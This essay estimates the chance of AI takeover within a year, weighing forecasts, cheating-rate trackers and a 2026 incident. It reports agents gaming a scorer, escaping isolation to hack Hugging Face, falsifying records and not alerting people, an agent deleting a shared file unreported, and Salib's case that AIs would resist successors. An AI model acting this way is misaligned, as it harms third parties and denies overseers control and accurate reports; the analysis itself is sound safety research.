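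Human extinction would be especially hard to cause because there are so many people. A catastrophe that killed 99% of them would leave about 80 million alive on several continents, though it could easily destroy every government.

Taking control would require much less of AI systems than causing extinction. They could keep people alive to run the power stations, so they would not have to operate without human maintainers, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet within a year. They would also have no reason to hunt down survivors on remote islands. RAND's finding therefore sets almost no upper bound on the chance of a takeover, even if it is right about extinction.

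RAND's analysts were also looking for a route that people could describe, and people's failure to think of one is weaker evidence when the opponent plans better than they do. A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how, but that confidence comes from thousands of past games between beginners and grandmasters. AI systems and governments have no such record. The possibility of an opponent that plans better than people is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as proof of safety, but it gives little reason to think that a route exists.

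Other estimates concern different outcomes. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term.

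Christiano estimates the risk of an AI takeover. He thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he would regard it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. So a reader could accept everything RAND and Marcus say about extinction and still agree with Christiano that the risk of takeover is high.

### Early evidence on persuasion and hacking

AI agents have already used deception on people. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention a July incident in which Anthropic's agents used social engineering, manipulating people instead of breaking into software. One incident can't show how often such attempts would work or how much they could achieve.

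Getting an officer to disobey orders is also much harder than tricking a stranger, and the officer would hear arguments from the other side. But a hostile system might not need to change average opinion. It might need only the help of a few people with the right access, or enough doubt among voters to delay a decision. An experiment that measured the average effect on thousands of participants would provide little information about either.

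BetaKit reports that, in his second lecture, Christiano said AI systems have also already proved skilled at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments. That fits the comparison of Mythos with a nation state.

Several governments have had hackers that skilled for years, however, and none has taken control of another country by hacking alone. AI could run far more attacks at once, so this record doesn't put a firm limit on what it could do. A tenfold rise in successful attacks would be a serious disruption, but it wouldn't show whether any number of attacks would be enough to take control of a country.

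### Why nobody can test it directly

A direct test would mean letting a powerful system try to overthrow a real government. If it succeeded, nobody could use the result. If it failed, the government would learn from the attempt and be better prepared for the next system. Safer exercises have to leave out the real government, the powerful system, or both.

Component tests measure one ability at a time. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports results that Christiano cited from a Center for AI Safety test, which gives AI real freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now does about 40%. This ability would help a system earn money, and it is improving fast, but the test did not include anyone trying to stop the AI.

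Component tests are also hard to combine because the abilities in the earlier table can replace each other to some extent. A system that couldn't control robots could pay people to do the work, and one that was bad at persuasion could use stolen secrets to threaten people instead. A low score on one ability therefore doesn't set an upper bound on the risk by itself. An argument from inability has to show that the system lacks an ability and that no takeover could succeed without it.

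In a war game, people play the government, the companies and the opposing AI, and referees decide what happens after each move. The AI Futures Project held about 25 such exercises while preparing its *AI 2027* scenario. They are useful for finding practical problems, such as two agencies each assuming that the other has the authority to close a data centre.

War games are much less useful for estimating who would win, because no player can invent a superhuman plan and the referees can only guess whether one would work. Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, showed how much the organisers' choices can affect the result. Paul Van Riper, a retired general who commanded the enemy side, sank much of the US fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side went on to win.

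There are also too few games to bound the risk tightly. Even if 25 games were perfectly realistic and independent, and none ended in a takeover, the true chance of a takeover could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. The games are neither perfectly realistic nor independent, so the real limit is looser.

Small groups have overpowered large states before. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He had better weapons, but also tens of thousands of local allies who wanted to be free of Aztec rule, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. As in Christiano's account, Cortés used existing divisions, which allowed a force far too small to win alone to lead a much larger one.

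Such cases show that superior numbers alone do not protect a society, but they can't provide a probability of AI takeover. People remember Cortés because he won, whereas Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Christiano himself says that AI takeover has no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past events from which to estimate how often it happens, and that any probability given for it is a subjective opinion.

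## Whether such systems would turn on people, and whether it would be noticed

A system able to overpower governments might never try to. Its propensity, or what it tends to do, is uncertain separately from its ability, and $P(A\mid R,C)$ depends on that propensity. Good behaviour in present models is evidence about $P(A\mid R,C)$ only if the training methods, and the character they produce, carry over from one generation to the next.

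Self-improvement would quickly change how models are trained. AIs doing the research would spend much of their time looking for new training methods, and they would also write the tasks and graders that shape each new model. Suppose each generation keeps the previous one's good character with probability $c$, and nobody repairs a loss. The chance that good character survives $k$ generations is then $c^k$. After ten generations, that is about 60% if $c$ is 95%, and about 90% if $c$ is 99%. Companies do repair faults, so these figures are too pessimistic for ordinary progress, in which ten generations take years. They would be more accurate if a company trained ten generations before anyone had finished studying the third.

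### How often current models cheat

The best numbers on propensity are about cheating. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists most of the rates below.

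| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a developer evidently has a lot of control over this tendency. Based on its own tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also thinks cheating depends heavily on the details of training and not only on raw ability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That is good news for developers who want to reduce cheating, but it means nobody can extend a trend in ability to forecast how likely the next model is to cheat.

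Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, points out that low rates of cheating also add up because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability is 98%.

Different tests give different cheating rates for the same model. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, and the runner-up had 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. On Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. In AISI's hacking tests, which put each model through 475 runs, the cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested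 for cheating cheated*. Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so those three models show no clear trend. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had previously evaluated, the news site Forkast reports.

None of these tests measures a tendency to seize control. Gray Swan argues that cheating when the stakes are low points to larger problems when they are higher. Anthropic published some support for this in August. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

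### Whether good training carries over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the cases a model was trained on. In May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that after older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on a test made of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories in which AIs behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

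A company can improve a safety score without improving the character the score is supposed to measure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them directly. But a developer can still train on similar tasks, and outsiders can't tell whether Astra's 0.8% came from such training or from better character.

In a December update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments show that training can generalize broadly, but if Lindsey is right, Anthropic can't yet count on this, even for models it has had months to study.

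In his lectures, Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He told Patel that better graders and fewer loopholes will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together could do better if they fail for different reasons. If three approaches each have a 40% chance of working and fail independently, there is a 22% chance that all three fail. If all three depend on the same assumption, such as people being able to follow a model's reasoning, that chance could be close to 60%. Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, but this means relying on systems whose own tendencies are in doubt.

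### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and without open internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

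Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model.

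Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent did refuse to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so. Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions, nearly always to fool the scorer rather than people.

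METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or anything that happened after 13 July. Agents later broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Patel thinks is the more worrying episode (*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, 2026).

### A rehearsal for takeover or a faulty test

Christiano says the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. The agents obtained access that nobody had given them, recruited other agents, divided up the work and used each gain to reach the next. In his view, the two main escalations missing were treating people as obstacles and seeking full control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had launched several helpers. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major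 warning shot, and possibly the last one.

Others blame the people who ran the test. The security company Recorded Future titled its piece *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers thought OpenAI called the event "unprecedented" to shift the blame from its staff to its AI.

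This reading has considerable support. The models were asked to hack in the test, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

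But the faulty test doesn't explain why the agents responded to it as they did. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had increased over the training runs behind the research model, partly because training had rewarded them. Agents had also learned in training to improvise ways of communicating. OpenAI admits that it can't ensure every task in such large runs is solvable, so impossible tasks will come up again. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the security and AI safety communities and mention further cases that came to light within weeks, including an attack on a software repository. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* goes through the mitigating factors and still calls this a misaligned AI, because the theory of misalignment predicted an AI that pursues its assigned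 task in a way nobody wanted.

The incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can break rules together without anyone designing them to, but much weaker evidence that they would try to rule people. These agents were trying to get a passing score. One that had organised much of the cheating seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the programs that the test had set them to break into. A system that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to keep control of a government, but a system with lasting goals might.

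### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's report gives the dates on which someone could have stopped the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI took the compromised service offline |
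| 7 July | The tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and the next day linked it to the attack |

OpenAI had its first sign about 55 days before it understood what was happening, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. This was also an easy case to detect, because the agents made little effort to hide from people and wrote out their reasoning at length.

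The delay came more from a lack of attention than from a lack of evidence. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A company could therefore considerably improve its chances of noticing such actions by using monitoring that already exists. But during an intelligence explosion, staff would have many more alerts to judge and much less time for each, and they might again decide to let a run continue.

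### Why passing a test is weak evidence

People could also look for hostile tendencies before a system has the chance to act on them, but the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because a model trained on thousands of tests may have learned how to act in situations that look like tests.

If a dangerous act never occurs in $n$ independent test runs, statisticians put the 95% upper limit on its true rate at about $3/n$. Suppose the system recognises the test in a share $w$ of the runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs provide any information, so the limit on the rate outside tests becomes

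$$q_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n(1-w)}$$

With 300 clean runs, it depends almost entirely on $w$.

| Share of runs in which the system recognises the test | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100%, which is no limit at all |

Testers rarely know $w$. A model's written reasoning gives some indication, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Asking the model about its conduct doesn't help much. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

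Current models are not especially good at gaming tests. Forkast describes a test in which Apollo, a group that looks for deception in AI models, checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would underperform on purpose. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to work out what the testers wanted, it got the purpose of the test completely wrong. This gives some reassurance about results from 2026, but much less about systems that have become better than people at most things.

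### Copies that fail together

A company might run a million copies of one model, and it is tempting to think of them as a million separate judgements, some of which would surely object to a bad plan. But the copies share the same weights, so a situation that leads one astray will probably lead others astray too. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the behaviour of any two copies, then $n$ copies provide as much information as

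$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With $\rho$ at 0.1, 700 copies are worth about ten, and with $\rho$ at 0.5 they are worth two.

The fact that none of the 700 attackers alerted a person in July is consistent with this. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was below 0.1%. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1% or their choices were closely linked. The agents also influenced one another. METR found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack jumped from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent's breakthrough.

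Correlated behavior across copies of an AI makes a successful takeover more likely, because a single rogue copy is fairly easy to stop. Correlated errors also make AI less useful for checking AI. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. Two monitors with independent errors would both miss 1%, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.8, they would both miss about 8%.

METR faced this problem in its own investigation. It had too many transcripts to read, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model made up about 5% of the attackers. One copy reviewed a plainly deceptive act by an attacker but did not make clear that it was deceptive. When METR asked for another review, the second copy suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR saw no sign that either copy was lying, but it could not rule out that the model had misled it elsewhere.

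Shared weights have an advantage too, since one correction reaches every copy, but they make the risk all or nothing. If there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and its copies are perfectly correlated, a company with a million copies has a 99% chance of having no dangerous ones and a 1% chance of having a million, rather than the roughly 10,000 it would have if the copies were independent.

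### Whether AI systems would refuse to improve themselves

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI systems may have their own reasons to avoid an intelligence explosion. The usual case for AI risk is that a more capable system with different goals threatens less capable ones, and Salib applies this to an AI that builds its own successor. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger one starts dismantling the hardware that the first runs on.

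The first AI might try to protect itself by copying its own goal into its successor. Salib replies that training often produces goals that only correlated with the rewarded one. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for food and sex. An AI's real goals would be hidden in its weights, and to copy them reliably it would have to solve a problem that human researchers haven't solved.

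In a shorter version of the paper, Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning an improved system with its own goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. AI systems would then see the danger before they could create it, and would hold off on improving themselves until they had solved alignment. He also thinks they could cooperate to resist competitive pressure. He predicts that progress would plateau for a time once AI reached roughly human level, at least if AI systems could decide.

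There is no sign of the plateau so far. GPT-4 could already explain the standard arguments for AI risk when Salib wrote. Two years later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and the company's pace had doubled. All ten agents in OpenAI's RSI Arena experiment trained the model they had been given. Salib could answer that these systems do not yet match humans in every respect, or that they lack lasting goals worth protecting.

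The second answer makes the argument less comforting by limiting it to systems that would defend their own goals against their developers' wishes. Such a system would have a similar motive to stop people from retraining or replacing it. Refusing to build a successor would protect it only if nobody else built one, and a company could turn to another model or to its human staff. AI systems would get around that by cooperating, which the Hugging Face agents showed they can do, but the ability to cooperate is also what they would need for a takeover.

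Salib's argument could therefore justify a lower $P(R)$, because it implies a delay in the loop, but it gives no reason to lower $P(A\mid R,C)$. In his account, self-improvement resumes once AI systems can align their successors with themselves, and those successors would share their predecessors' goals, whatever people wanted.

### How much weight good behaviour deserves

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more reassured than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project by the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice. When the two debated in November, Patel named how much this matters as a crux of their disagreement. Erdil also thinks an explosion is less likely than Kokotajlo does.

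It is real evidence. Current models have learned a good deal of ordinary decency from human writing, and the veto of the email shows this even in the middle of an attack. The hundredfold drop OpenAI measured suggests that good instructions and software can make the same model behave well.

But the models people use every day are a selected sample, because companies choose which models to release and add safeguards first. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, as the systems in a self-improvement loop would be. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part, so a model can be pleasant to its users and still join an attack under other conditions.

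Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to expect the niceness to fade. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to play a helpful character, while training on long tasks gives it goals based on success. Companies add more of the second kind of training as they seek more capable agents. AI researchers in a fast loop would probably add far more of it, because tasks with automatic graders are the easiest to produce. Erdil's evidence therefore applies best to the first systems in an explosion, which would still resemble today's models, and least to the later ones that might be able to overpower governments.

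## Turning the parts into one probability

The evidence is thin enough that a careful reader could put each of the four factors anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Multiplying four such numbers gives anything from 0.0001 to about 0.13, a 1,300-fold range, although each factor varies only sixfold.

| Value of all four factors | Chance of takeover within the year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.18 | 0.1% |
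| 0.32 | 1% |
| 0.56 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 13% |

If two people each multiply four factors to get a probability, and one puts every factor at 0.32 while the other puts every factor at 0.56, they disagree by less than a factor of two at each step. But their final probabilities are about 1% and 10%, a tenfold difference.

The limits of 0.1 and 0.6 are judgements, so the 13% is not an upper bound. Nobody has shown that the factors can't all be 0.8, which would give 41%.

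### Factors that rise and fall together

The middle of each range is 0.35, and multiplying these midpoints gives 1.5%. That estimate can be badly wrong if the factors depend on something in common.

Imagine a forecaster who thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with all four factors at 0.6, or safe, with all four at 0.1. Each factor averages 0.35, but the average of the two risks, 13% and 0.01%, is 6.5%. The formula still works if the forecaster conditions each factor on the earlier ones. A runaway loop is six times as likely in the dangerous world, so once the loop has run away, the chance of being in that world rises from 50% to 86%. The second factor is therefore 0.53, not 0.35. The third and fourth are 0.59 and 0.60, and the product of all four is again 6.5%.

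Speed is the most obvious influence the real factors share. A faster intelligence explosion gives its developer a larger lead, leaves defenders less time, and produces systems less like the ones people have studied. Each of these effects raises one of the later factors.

Some links lower the risk instead. One topic of the November debate that Patel hosted was whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. An AI that cheats on its research tasks is a poor researcher, so self-improvement may be less likely to run away in the worlds where the systems would be most hostile. Salib's argument that AI systems would be reluctant to build their own successors also suggests a lower risk. The links through speed are probably stronger, since they affect every later step, but nobody has measured any of these links.

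### The multiple-stage objection

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known chain of this kind in 2021, for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The first four of his six steps appear in a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments:

- developers become able to build such systems at a reasonable cost (65%);
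- they have strong incentives to do so (80%);
- safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).

These multiply to about 14%. Carlsmith gave 40% to the next step, that the systems permanently disempower humanity, and 95% to the last, that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying by these two brings the probability to about 5%.

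Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the weakness of estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps. He argues that almost any event looks unlikely when split into enough steps. People hesitate to give a step 95%, so each extra step lowers the total. Six steps at 70% give 12%, while six at 90% give 53%. People also tend to forget how much their estimate for a later step should change if the earlier ones have happened, and they may leave out other ways the event could happen.

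In August 2015, for example, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chances at the last two should have been well above 50%.

Carlsmith later raised his figure to about 10%, according to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2023), an entry in an essay contest. Bates also asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step and the overall probability of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, but the average overall answer was 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

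We can't tell from the gap which figure is nearer the truth. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, and multiplying a chain of probabilities guards against that mistake. Yudkowsky's complaint applies less to the four factors used here than to Carlsmith's six steps, because there are fewer of them and each covers every route to its condition. A forecaster can still go wrong by forgetting that $F$ applies only once the other three conditions hold.

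### A typical case and an average

Bates argues that the published figures are too high because they ignore how uncertain each step is. Bates borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why humanity sees no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times.

Low answers affect the result most. A single answer of 10% cuts the total to a tenth, and no later answer can raise it again because no probability exceeds 100%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the risks across runs, which averages their logarithms instead of the risks themselves.

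1.6% is the wrong number for a decision, though Bates is right that most combinations of answers give a low risk. If half of all possible worlds had a risk of 0.1% and the other half a risk of 30%, the geometric mean would be 1.7%. But AI would take over about 15 of every 100 planets drawn from those worlds, and an insurer whose premiums covered only two takeovers would go bankrupt. Nearly all of the 15% average comes from the dangerous half, so it would hardly change if the safe half were ten times safer.

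The average in Bates's simulation can't fall far below 18.7% either, because the average product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. The simulation does show how unevenly the risk is spread across possible worlds, which Bates takes as a reason to spend more on finding out which kind we live in.

The simulation also combines one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment, although someone who is pessimistic about the first is probably pessimistic about the second. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If pessimistic answers do tend to go together, extreme probabilities are more common than in the simulation, and the average is higher.

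### Why counting gives no bound

The $3/n$ limit used earlier for clean test runs can in principle bound the risk of any event that has never happened. If the event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

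| To show that the risk per trial is below | Trials needed without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

A comparable trial would be a year in which AI systems could do all of AI research, a company let them, and people tried to stay in control. There have been no such years. If we counted ordinary years instead, the four since ChatGPT appeared would give an upper limit of about 53% per year, using the exact equation because $3/n$ is too rough for so few trials. Counting 300 model releases would give an upper limit of 1% per release, but that limit would apply only to models that couldn't have taken over anyway.

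A history without an AI takeover would also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. People who had lost control to AI would probably not be studying the risk, so almost anyone who does study it will find no takeover in the past.

Engineers can also bound the risk of a rare disaster by testing a system's components thousands of times and combining their failure rates, but even that can fail. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster. For AI takeover, nobody has failure rates even for the components.

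### What forecasters actually predicted

That leaves judgement, but most of the probabilities that forecasters gave in autumn 2026 are for other events. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for human extinction within the next decade. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which is about four years rather than ten. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but it gives no date.

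| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers go at full speed | Next year | Significantly more than 10% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | Next year | About 33% |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | By the end of 2027 | Likely |
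| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | 10% to 20% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction caused by AI | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction caused by AI | None given | At least 10% |

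Only Christiano's takeover figures, from his interview with Patel, estimate something close to the event defined at the start. If developers go at full speed, he expects superintelligence about a third of the time and takeover significantly more than a tenth of the time. He must therefore think that a superintelligence, once built, has a chance well above 0.3 of trying to take over and succeeding. That requires $A$ and $F$ to average more than 0.55, near the top of the range. A reader who finds his forecast of superintelligence plausible could still reject his total by disagreeing about either factor.

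His view is unusual even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. It also notes that the community is small, and that two of its most alarmed members, Christiano and Cotra, are married to each other. Forecasters who talk to each other and read the same METR assessment each provide much less than one independent opinion.

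### The move back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, has moved its forecasts by years in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group pushed that back to 2034, and Kokotajlo gave his own forecast as "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In August 2026 he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November all the group's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason.

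The group was surprised by the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that they derived from the report. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then tried several ways of extending recent trends.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| AI uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
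| Share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| The group's model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of these methods extend recent figures from one company. The last row comes from a model that had just made a large error. The group discarded the more than 96% of runs that didn't match the new evidence, so the February date depends on how the model behaves in extreme runs. The group published quickly and warned that the post might contain modelling errors, though it doubted they would change the main conclusions.

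Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Part of the answer is that well-informed outsiders had expected much less. According to Zvi's account of the assessment, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

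A date that one report can move by three years is a poor basis for ruling anything out, including an intelligence explosion in the next few months. The group was still reasonable to revise its date, since a forecaster who never did so after a surprise would be worse.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to the software-only singularity, the idea that better AI could keep speeding up research for many factors of ten without more chips. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably speed up a great deal.

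Patel opened the debate by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but that he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

Estimates of 20% and 50% are closer than they sound. In odds, they are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. Both men agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a better plan either way.

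The gap matters more for the coming twelve months. Erdil's 10% to 20%, spread evenly over three years, is about 3% to 7% a year, below the 0.1 used above as the bottom of the range. With $P(R)$ at 0.05 and the other three factors each at 0.6, the total is about 1%. He probably expects most of the risk to fall in the later years, which would make the total for the coming year even lower.

### The 2022 tournament

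Much lower numbers were common only a few years ago. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Hadshar gives the median answers on AI.

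| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures do not directly contradict Christiano's, because a takeover that left most people alive would not count in either row. But superforecasters who put the chance of mass death from AI by 2030 at 1 in 10,000 evidently didn't expect anything like his scenario soon.

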